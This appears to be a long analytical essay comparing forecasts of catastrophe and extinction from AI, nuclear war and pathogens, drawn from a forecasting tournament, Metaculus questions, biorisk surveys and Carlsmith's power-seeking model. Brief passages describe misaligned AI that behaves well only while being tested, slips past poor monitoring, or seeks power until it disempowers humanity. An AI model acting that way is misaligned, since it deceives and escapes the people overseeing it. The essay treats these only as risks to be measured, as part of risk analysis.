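Superforecasters rated nuclear weapons the most likely cause of a catastrophe and AI the most likely cause of extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts suggests that they saw roughly an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, and a 2% chance for a nuclear one, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. Many forecasters thought a nuclear war would spare remote islands and much of the Southern Hemisphere. Some argued similarly that a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes, but others replied that advanced AI could develop weapons nobody has yet thought of.

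The experts gave higher estimates of risk than the superforecasters. About 30 AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%. For nuclear weapons, 13 specialists gave 8% and 0.55%. These nuclear estimates were about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but over seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this may reflect disagreement about nuclear winter more than about the chance of war. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists the median expert's estimates of total risk as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. The AI and nuclear figures come from different specialists, so these totals cannot be used to check them.

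Ord's estimate of 10% for AI is higher than the superforecasters' partly because he was estimating existential catastrophe, not just extinction. He and the superforecasters agree only loosely on the ratios between risks, though Hadshar writes that they agree. Ord rates AI as a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it as about five times as dangerous. They also rank engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons in the opposite order from him. The two sets of figures are not fully independent, because the organisers' notes on the nuclear question listed Ord's estimate among the earlier forecasts.

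### When AI uses another weapon

Under the institute's rule, nuclear weapons count as a cause of a catastrophe if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement in the preceding year. Deaths from nuclear winter count along with those from the blasts. To help apply the rule, the organisers added that the weapons did not cause the event if their unexpected failure would not have dramatically lowered its probability.

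Suppose an AI system in a military warning network reports an attack that is not happening, and the false alarm starts a nuclear war. This is a nuclear catastrophe because most of the victims would have lived if the weapons had failed. The corresponding AI question asked for the probability that "artificial intelligence will cause human extinction" or reduce the population below 5,000. On an ordinary reading, an AI system that starts a war that kills everyone has caused human extinction, so the same war would belong in both the nuclear and AI rows.

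By contrast, a superintelligent system that set out to kill everyone might fire nuclear missiles but have a virus ready in case they failed. If the missiles had failed, the outcome would have been almost the same, so under the institute's rule the weapons are not a cause and the catastrophe counts only under AI. The rule therefore counts accidents involving AI twice, but it may count a determined attack only once if the AI system has other means available.

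Pathogens raise the same difficulty, because a virus that an AI system designed and released would fit both rows. Under a rule like the nuclear one, a virus that terrorists designed with an AI model's help would count in both rows only if the terrorists would probably have failed without the model.

The teams' written arguments show that forecasters had such cases in mind when they estimated AI risk. Hadshar's summary of how they thought AI could cause a catastrophe includes nuclear weapons, bioweapons and attacks on supply chains. One team mentioned the use of AI in already dangerous areas, such as war and pathogens. Another thought AI could either raise or lower other risks, since it might make a nuclear first strike more or less feasible, and might help people develop treatments as well as bioweapons. The AI row therefore includes some risk from AI's interaction with other dangers. It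 is harder to tell how much of the nuclear row involves AI, because the institute's summary of the nuclear arguments focuses on past near misses, the rarity of nuclear attacks and the severity of nuclear winter.

The one-year limit in the nuclear rule also affects disasters that come in sequence. A war might leave a few million people alive, and a natural pandemic might kill the last of them twenty years later. If the institute applied the same limit to extinction, the war would not count as the cause, even though the pandemic could never have killed eight billion people. The case would fall under natural pathogens, where the median estimate of 0.0018% allows such cases very little probability.

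### Why the parts add to less than the whole

The superforecasters' estimates for individual causes of extinction add up to less than half of their stated total. Correlation between the causes cannot explain the gap, because overlap makes a total smaller than the sum of its parts. Counting an AI-triggered nuclear war twice cannot explain it either, because that would raise the sum. For catastrophes, treating the five causes as independent gives a total of 7.8%, which is further from the stated 9.05% than the simple sum is.

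One possible explanation for the gap is that the list leaves out some causes. The institute did not ask for separate estimates for man-made climate change, conventional war or unforeseen technologies. These could easily account for the gap in the catastrophe column, which is 1.07 percentage points, or 12% of the total, since the comparable rows in Ord's table make up 29% of its sum.

For extinction, missing causes are a less convincing explanation. They would have to contribute 0.53 percentage points, more than AI does, although superforecasters considered AI by far the most likely cause on the list. The explanation is even less convincing for 2050, where the total is 0.3% but AI, nuclear weapons and natural dangers other than pathogens add up to about 0.04%. The institute gives no pathogen estimates for 2050, but even adding those for 2100 brings the sum to only 0.053%. Causes not on the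 list would then account for over 80% of the extinction risk up to 2050 and about half of it up to 2100.

The catastrophe and extinction gaps could also come from the pathogen estimates, which were collected late. The tournament's funders worried that discussing how pathogens might kill everyone would spread dangerous information, so the organisers left those questions out and asked them afterwards in a one-off survey. Most participants answered it, but they may have differed from the full group. Among superforecasters who took the survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The pathogen estimate would need to be 2.9% instead of 1.8% to close the catastrophe gap, which is possible, but it would need to be about 46 times as high to close the extinction gap.

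Interactions could also make the total larger than the sum of its components. A forecaster might have assumed a calm world when estimating each component but not when estimating the total. The 10% threshold could also raise the total, because disasters that fall short of it separately can pass it together. If a war kills 6% of humanity and an unrelated pandemic kills another 6% within the same five years, the combined deaths count as a catastrophe, though neither disaster does alone.

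Interactions could also explain the extinction gap of 0.53 percentage points if 6% of all catastrophes were followed by a second disaster that killed the survivors. That figure is not absurd, but the institute's summary of the forecasters' arguments about extinction gives little sign that they expected survivors of one disaster to die in the next. In that summary, the forecasters stressed how hard it is to kill the last isolated groups.

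The simplest explanation is that the median estimates for separate risks need not add up to the median estimate for the total. This can happen with just three forecasters who each give consistent estimates for two risks that cannot both occur.

| Forecaster | Risk A | Risk B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Third | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 5% |
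| Mean | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The medians for the two risks add to 2%, but the median total is 5%. Two of the three forecasters expect serious trouble, but from different risks. Each is an outlier on one risk, so the median for that risk does not reflect the large estimate. The large estimates do raise the median total, because most of the group thinks that something is fairly likely to go wrong. The mean total equals the sum of the means for the two risks, however the forecasters disagree.

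This explanation can be tested using a later analysis of the individual answers, which converted the extinction forecasts of superforecasters and experts into yearly risks and excluded answers of exactly zero. The median forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and natural dangers other than pathogens add to 0.014% a year, about half the median forecast of total risk, 0.029%. The mean forecasts for the same causes add to 0.149%, about 90% of the mean forecast of total risk, 0.165%. Pathogens and unlisted causes could plausibly account for the remaining tenth.

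Much of the gap therefore probably comes from using medians. The test does not rule out incoherence, because a few very pessimistic people largely determine the means, and they may have been consistent even if a more typical superforecaster wrote 1% for the total and far smaller numbers for every part. A better test would compare each person's total with the sum of their components. Until someone does this, the gap is not good evidence that the superforecasters believed in strong interactions.

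### Pessimists about one danger and pessimists about all

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that forecasts were highly correlated across topics. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This correlation is between people's estimates and doesn't show that the risks themselves are related. If one forecaster gives 10% to each of two risks and another gives 1% to each, their forecasts are perfectly correlated, even though both may believe the risks are independent.

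The correlation may come from people's general views about how fragile civilisation is, their temperament, or their social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about existential risk.

Uncertainty about which forecaster to believe does, however, make the two risks positively correlated. Someone who trusts the two people above equally would put each risk at 5.5%. Both catastrophes would occur in 1% of futures if the pessimist is right and 0.01% if the optimist is right, for an average of 0.505%. Independent risks of 5.5% would occur together only 0.30% of the time. The correlation slightly lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, from 10.7% to 10.5%.

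The correlation also limits the median effect. If forecasters ranked in the same order on every question, the same person would give the median answer each time, and the medians would add up to the median total if that person's answers were consistent. The tournament's forecasters followed this pattern on average, but not perfectly. Their estimates also differed by many orders of magnitude, so a modest number of people with unusual worries could still make the sum of the medians very different from the median total.

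### The forecasts that assume AGI

The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI. The institute added some in the follow-up survey, asking participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would.

Hadshar reports that when superforecasters made this assumption, their median estimate of extinction risk from AI rose from 0.225% to 1%, among the 78 who took the survey. AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

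In the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction. In the survey, as Hadshar quotes it, they asked, "What is the probability of human extinction by [2100/2200]?" The survey question assumes that AGI exists, but it also covers extinction from other causes. Hadshar mentions that the definitions of extinction differed slightly, but labels both answers as AI extinction risk.

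If respondents took the survey question literally, their answers are better compared with the tournament forecasts of extinction risk from any cause. The median forecast was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, matching the survey answers of superforecasters and AI experts. On this reading, assuming AGI by 2070 does not raise either median. The comparison is imperfect because fewer people took the survey, and the tournament's expert median includes specialists in other fields.

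Many respondents probably did answer about AI, since they had just been told to imagine AGI. If they all did, their answers are reasonably consistent. The median superforecaster thought there was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. A 1% risk in those futures contributes 0.13 points to the overall 0.225%. The other 0.095 points must come from the remaining 87% of futures, where the risk would be about 0.11%. Extinction from AI would then be roughly nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it. Medians can't be reliably multiplied or added, so this only checks that the answers are not wildly inconsistent.

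The forecasters could therefore have believed the effect was anywhere from none to more than a quadrupling. The estimates for 2200 are ambiguous in the same way. Superforecasters gave 3% by then if AGI arrived by 2070, but an extra century adds danger from wars and pathogens as well as from AI.

Conditioning on AGI also excludes some futures, such as one in which a nuclear war or pandemic kills everyone in 2050, before anyone builds AGI. The estimated risk from one danger could therefore fall while the risk from another rose, and a single percentage for extinction from any cause would not show either change. The survey measured how assuming a date for AGI changed the estimates, not whether AI makes nuclear war or pandemics more likely.

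### Are the forecasts too unreliable to use?

There is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If that is right, a government that based its policies on the tournament would be treating guesses as measurements. The spread of answers supports this objection, since the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of zero.

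The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. When the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. An institute employee, commenting personally on its announcement, thought the wording would have affected tournament participants less, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate a thousandfold, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

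About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually willing to take strange scenarios seriously. The "AI experts" also may not have been people who built AI systems. *The Extinction Tournament*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. However, he met only a small fraction of the participants.

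Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share its best arguments. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. Some participants also blamed slow written discussions, lost motivation, or replies that arrived after they had forgotten the details of a question.

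The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025. Some AI forecasts had proved wrong much earlier. When the institute published its AI results, the superforecasters' estimate of the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was already too low, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy was outside their 90% range.

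These failures are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' slow timelines for AI, and so perhaps their low estimates of AI risk. They do not show that the experts' 3% is right, because a person can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be correct that it will not kill everyone. Equal performance on near-term questions also does not help much in choosing between 0.38% and 3%, because the forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed about the short run. The institute plans another check in 2030. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it lists forecasts of deadly public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons among those it will follow, and hopes to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

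The organisers, Karger and colleagues, accept much of the criticism and acknowledge that even skilled forecasters may be limited in what they can anticipate about rare or unprecedented events. They argue that a shared set of questions and numbers helps people see where they disagree, and so gives policy debates a starting point. This is a weaker claim than saying the forecasts are accurate, and the tournament supports it better. Without precise questions, for example, it would be difficult to discover that experts and superforecasters disagree much more about whether a nuclear catastrophe could kill everyone than about whether one will happen.

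Some decisions also depend less on the exact probabilities than the objection implies. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When it asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, superforecasters in the follow-up survey put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall. A donor who followed their advice on the extra $10,000 would rely on their judgement about which risks are underfunded, and would not need to know whether the probability of extinction from AI is 0.38% or 3%.

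## Conditional forecasts on Metaculus and in a study of AI-enabled pandemics

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were asked about most dangers one at a time, so readers can only infer how they thought those dangers were related. Forecasters can state such a relation directly by giving conditional probabilities. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have done this since 2018 for the causes of a global catastrophe. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published conditional forecasts of epidemics that people might start with the help of AI.

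### A catastrophe first, then its cause

A Metaculus user named Tamay began Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* in October 2018. Its opening question, Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), covers any fall of that size within five years, whatever the cause. Further questions assume that such a catastrophe happens and ask whether it will be due to AI, nuclear war, biotechnology or some other danger. Multiplying the two answers gives the chance of a catastrophe from one cause:

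P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe)

The latest forecast for the opening question was 35%, with 413 forecasters, made between late October 2025 and June 2026. The forecast for AI's share was 25% in June 2026, with 468 forecasters. Multiplying the two gives about 8.8%, roughly four times the 2.13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for an AI catastrophe of the same size by the same date.

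Forecasters disagree widely about the AI share. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast was 28%, with a range of 13% to 54%.

The AI share can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In October 2024, Metaculus put the total at 30% and the AI share at 37%, or 11.1% for AI and 18.9% for everything else. In the latest figures, AI has fallen to 8.8% and everything else has risen to about 26%. If the AI risk had stayed at 11.1% while the total rose to 35%, the AI share would still have dropped to 32%. Nearly half of the fall in the share therefore comes from higher forecasts for other dangers.

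### Catastrophes with several causes

*Probability of AI caused disaster*, an analysis of forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, quotes a rule that counts a catastrophe as an AI failure if it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The word "principally" suggests that each catastrophe has one main cause, but it leaves unclear which cause is the main one when terrorists release a virus that an AI system designed for them.

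The rule is also broader than the question's title, which refers to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". If a dictator killed a tenth of humanity with obedient autonomous weapons, that would count under the rule even though the AI had not failed. The 8.8% therefore includes misalignment and an unknown amount of misuse.

Metaculus also hosts a question from the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000. AI counts as a cause if the event would have been extremely unlikely without it, which resembles the tournament's rule for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system would probably count as an AI event here, but many forecasters would presumably call it a nuclear catastrophe under the Ragnarök rule.

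The Ragnarök shares below do not have to add to 100%, because each comes from a separate question with its own forecasters. They also come from different dates. The nuclear figure was on Metaculus in 2025, the biotechnology figure is from an undated copy of the question by Tamay, and the last three figures appeared with a question on "other risks" that Tamay added in December 2021.

| Cause | Share, given a catastrophe | Share × 35% |
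|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 27% | 9.5% |
| AI failure | 25% | 8.8% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 7.7% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 7.2% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 3.5% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 3.2% |
| Sum | 114% | 40% |

Nanotechnology, the seventh cause in the series, would raise the sum slightly. Another set of forecasts for all seven causes added to 132%.

The shares should add to more than 100% if the questions can count more than one catastrophe. For example, a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity in 2030 and an engineered virus could do the same in 2060. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the series creator's summary of the forecasts, gave almost this example and noted that the questions did not seem to be limited to the first catastrophe. Treating the six products in the table as independent gives a 33.9% chance of at least one catastrophe,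 close to the 35% that forecasters gave directly.

The agreement may be a coincidence. Only 33 people answered the question on other risks, compared with 468 for AI, and people who worry about a danger are probably more likely to answer the question about it. That would inflate every share, and the sum would exceed 100% even if nobody expected two catastrophes.

Even consistent shares would reveal little about how the risks interact. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to destabilise relations between nuclear powers and counts the resulting wars as nuclear war. Another thinks AI has no effect on nuclear war but worries more about false alarms unrelated to AI. Both could give AI 25% and nuclear war 22%, because the questions cover which cause to blame for a catastrophe, not whether one cause made another more likely.

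### From catastrophe to near-extinction

Other questions in the series cover the chance that a catastrophe of a given kind would reduce the population by 95% or more. The latest forecasts were 30% for AI and 5% for nuclear war. Multiplying these by the chances in the table gives a 2.6% chance of near-extinction from AI and a 0.4% chance from nuclear war.

In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay used an earlier set of forecasts to estimate the total chance of near-extinction. If at most one near-extinction event can occur, the total is the sum of the individual probabilities, 3.67%. If the events are independent, it is 3.64%. The total cannot be lower than the largest individual probability, 2.6%.

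Tamay then argued that the true figure was probably closer to 3.67%, because catastrophes are positively correlated, as when a nuclear war makes biological warfare more likely. But positive correlation lowers the total when the individual probabilities are fixed, so the figure should be below 3.64%. The argument would work only if forecasters had estimated biological risk assuming no nuclear war, and the questions contain no such instruction. The mistake makes little difference here, since the error is at most about one percentage point.

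The method of combining forecasts matters more. Tamay used a version that gives more weight to people with good track records. At one point the weighted forecasts implied a 3.7% chance of near-extinction by 2100, compared with 12.2% for the unweighted ones. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives weighted forecasts from September 2023 of 6.16% for an AI catastrophe, up from 3.06% in June 2022, and 3.39% for near-extinction from AI. All the other causes with a near-extinction forecast added up to 0.27%. Tamay thought the forecasts deserved to be taken "at least somewhat seriously" but found little evidence that people who forecast well over months can also do so over decades.

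### Epidemics that AI helps people start

Forecasters answering the Ragnarök questions assume a catastrophe and predict its cause. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) instead asked how likely an epidemic would be if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, had a particular capability. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters.

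Participants in the pandemic study estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The threshold in the Ragnarök series is far higher, at least 800 million deaths at today's population. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a baseline probability of 0.3% for the year. Participants then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some level of capability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in a scenario where, by early 2026, an AI system matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

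Another scenario supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

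The 0.3% baseline was an overall forecast for 2028 that allowed for whatever AI progress the respondent expected, so it is not the risk in a world without capable AI. Suppose an expert gave both median forecasts and thought there was a 10% chance of AI matching the virologists by early 2026. Those futures, at 1.5% risk, would contribute 0.15 percentage points to the 0.3%, leaving a risk of about 0.17% in the other 90% of futures. The risk would then be nine times as high with the capability as without it, although the published medians differ by a factor of five. An expert who gave exactly these two medians could not consistently have put the chance of the capability above 20%, because those futures alone would then contribute more than 0.3%.

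Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Experts who stood by their conditional forecasts should therefore have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests this did not happen. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in work that began after August 2025. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The mix of respondents was different, so the result doesn't show that anyone broke a commitment. But it is a reason to doubt that informed forecasters put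 the risk at 1.5% once the capability exists.

Parry and colleagues studied a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to LLMs and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet-only group to succeed. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

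They also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the other group succeeded, the median forecast rose to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in success rate therefore only about doubled the forecast risk. This is plausible, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

### What a question about misalignment would need

These forecasts concern people who misuse AI or have accidents with its help, not how misaligned AI affects the risk of a pandemic. It is unclear whether an epidemic would count as "human-caused" if an AI system released the virus against its developers' wishes. Multiplying a pandemic estimate by five is therefore not a valid way to account for misalignment.

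A parallel question about misalignment would have to separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. If forecasters compared a world containing a misaligned superintelligence with the present world, some of the difference in risk would come from the superintelligence's abilities, which criminals could use even if it were perfectly aligned. A better comparison would be between two worlds with equally capable and equally widespread systems that are misaligned in only one of the worlds.

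The condition also has to be observable. It is easy to check whether an AI system matches a team of virologists on a test, but a misaligned system might behave well whenever anyone was testing it. The question could instead assume that independent evaluators had caught a system pursuing forbidden goals. But developers might shut down a system that had been caught, so the forecast could be lower than for a system whose misalignment nobody had noticed.

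The outcome also needs an attribution rule, and two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions show how difficult it is to write one. *Probability of AI caused disaster* explains that the AI system must behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that a person ordered it to cause does not count. This usefully excludes deliberate misuse, but the questions also exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor an AI system properly. A question about misalignment should include those cases, because poor monitoring is one of the most likely reasons for a misaligned system to succeed. It would also have to specify whether a pandemic counts if the AI system persuaded a person to release the virus.

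### Choosing which conditions to ask about

Most conditions that forecasters could consider would hardly change their estimates, so McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for ones that would. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each which events would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree branches according to whether each event happens, and each branch ends with a new estimate of extinction risk. The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then assessed.

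McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of extinction at 1%. One event has a 10% chance and would raise the estimate to 5%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to about 0.56%, so the average remains 1%. The expected change is 0.8 percentage points. Another event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Its expected change is 0.1 points, so asking about the first event is more useful.

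Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question was about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value, while the best popular question scored 0.28%. These scores are rough because there were only eight forecasters.

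One of the five highest-rated questions was whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would prove feasible. It scored 1.37%, nearly five times as much as the best popular question. This is some evidence that the superforecasters saw a connection between biological danger and extinction from AI, perhaps because an AI system could use such a pathogen.

However, the method will miss some interactions. Interviewees had to choose events they considered at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had occurred. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters gave only a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and nuclear specialists gave 8%. Someone with those views could not have started a tree with a nuclear catastrophe, even if they thought it would greatly affect AI risk. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to learn about AI risk soon, but it tends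 to exclude rare disasters whose effects should be included in a model of interacting catastrophes.

Even good indicators may do little to resolve disagreement about AI risk. In a separate project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, whose estimates of the risk were 22.7 percentage points apart. One of the best indicators that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

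### Causes and clues

A conditional forecast can differ from the baseline because the condition may cause the outcome or because it may be evidence about what the world is like. The laboratory trial is a clear example of the second. Its results did not make terrorists less capable, but forecasters lowered their estimates because they learned that LLMs were less helpful than they had thought.

An event can be strong evidence of a higher risk without causing any of it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.1%, and an 80% chance that it is slow, in which case the risk is 0.1%. The baseline risk is then 0.3%. If AI passes the virology test only when progress is fast, the risk given a pass is 1.1%, nearly four times the baseline. But because passing the test has no effect on the risk in this example, a regulator who banned models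 that passed it, and left every other advance alone, would not reduce the risk.

The median expert gave 1.5% before the test result, and other forecasters gave 0.3% after it. One possible explanation is that experts who expected the capability after 2030 imagined it arriving by early 2026 as part of a world in which AI had also advanced very fast in many other ways. The actual result came early without all of those other advances. It's also possible that the later respondents had not heard of the result or did not think the test measured anything that mattered.

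The forecasts about safeguards have a similar problem, although holding the AI capability fixed removes part of it. A country that requires screening of synthetic genetic material may also have better laboratories and police, which would make the law look more effective than it is. A government may also pass the law only after narrowly avoiding an attack, which would make it look less effective than it is.

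Forecasts of risk that depend on when AGI arrives are especially easy to misread. *Probability of AI caused disaster* gives Metaculus estimates of existential risk of 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, 29% if it arrives in the 2030s, 12% between 2040 and 2060, and 8% after that. According to the analysis, a similar pattern in forecasts about superintelligence means that forecasters think earlier development greatly increases the risk. They may think so, because early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe. But early AGI would also be evidence that powerful AI is easy to build, and so hard to control, in which case delaying one project might achieve little.

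Mixing causes and clues in a conditional forecast does not matter when calculating a total, but a person deciding what to ban or fund needs the causal effect alone. To isolate it, a survey could ask forecasters to imagine that a government decided by coin toss whether to allow the release of a capable model. The toss would give no information about the rest of the world, so any difference between the forecasts with and without the release would have to come from the release itself.

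### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nobody can score the Ragnarök forecasts about the cause of a catastrophe unless one occurs by 2100, and there is a 65% chance on Metaculus' own figures that none will. Forecasts with rarer conditions are even less likely to be scored. A forecaster who gives a probability for a pandemic after a nuclear war will almost certainly never learn whether it was reasonable, and so has little reason to spend time on it.

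Even if the condition is met, the result may do little to show which forecast was better. Experts who gave a 0.3% chance of an epidemic in 2028 and those who gave 1.5% will probably both see a year without one, an outcome that is almost equally likely under either forecast.

Forecasts can still be checked against each other, and some are inconsistent. *Probability of AI caused disaster* reports a 7% forecast on Metaculus that humanity will be extinct five years after the first general AI system, and a 2% forecast that AI will cut the population below 5,000 by 2100. If AI would be responsible for nearly all the extinctions in the first forecast, both can be right only if the chance of AGI arriving in time to cause extinction by 2100 is below about 29%. Yet forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI before 2030 at around 50% or higher. Different people probably answered each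 question, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, but nobody should multiply the published figures together without checking that they are consistent.

Extinction questions also give people a reason to answer "no". Someone who bets on extinction in a prediction market cannot collect if they are right. On Manifold, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this by asking whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 and having the question close in 2027 without an answer. Traders can profit if the forecast moves in their favour before then. The forecast stood at 13% when a similar question without this feature stood at 5%. The incentives might explain the difference, or Yudkowsky's question might have attracted people who share his pessimism. His design also rewards people for predicting other traders' opinions, much as reciprocal scoring did in the tournament.

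Metaculus users earn points instead of winning bets, but they too can score well on an extinction question only if humanity survives. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one reader worried that people exploited this by entering the lowest possible forecast. Another replied that the reward was almost worthless, since the chance that in 2100 Metaculus would still exist and a user would be alive and still care about the points was about 1 in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh so small a reward. The incentive should also be weaker for the opening Ragnarök question, because a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave most forecasters alive to collect their points.

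## Carlsmith's model with competing catastrophes added

Metaculus users who answer the Ragnarök questions imagine a catastrophe and then name its cause. Other people start by listing what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, then give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) set out a model of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and several later modellers have adapted it. In 2023 one of them changed it so that AI causes a catastrophe only if it does so before people make AI safe and before something else destroys humanity.

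### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

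| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
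| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that does not quite fit the premises. He was very uncertain about the number and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% but gave only the new total. Raising the first premise to 100% would increase the product only to 7.9%, so if he kept the same structure, he must have raised the probability of at least one other premise.

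None of the premises covers nuclear war, pandemics or any other danger besides AI. Carlsmith says in passing that people will probably be able to build APS systems if no catastrophe interrupts science, without giving a probability for such a catastrophe. But if 65% is his overall chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070, it already allows for a war that ends AI research in 2040, and the 5% needs no correction. He says the 65% comes mainly from his forecast of AI progress, so any allowance for war is probably small.

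The same question arises for success at alignment, where it matters more. In explaining his 40% for the third premise, Carlsmith notes that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. His estimate therefore already includes some chance that researchers solve the problem in time, and subtracting a further chance of this from the product of his probabilities may count the same futures twice.

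### A contest about loss of control

Open Philanthropy (2023) (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that would inform its staff's views on AI. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced this AI Worldviews Contest. For one of the contest's two questions, entrants had to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system". AGI here meant roughly AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

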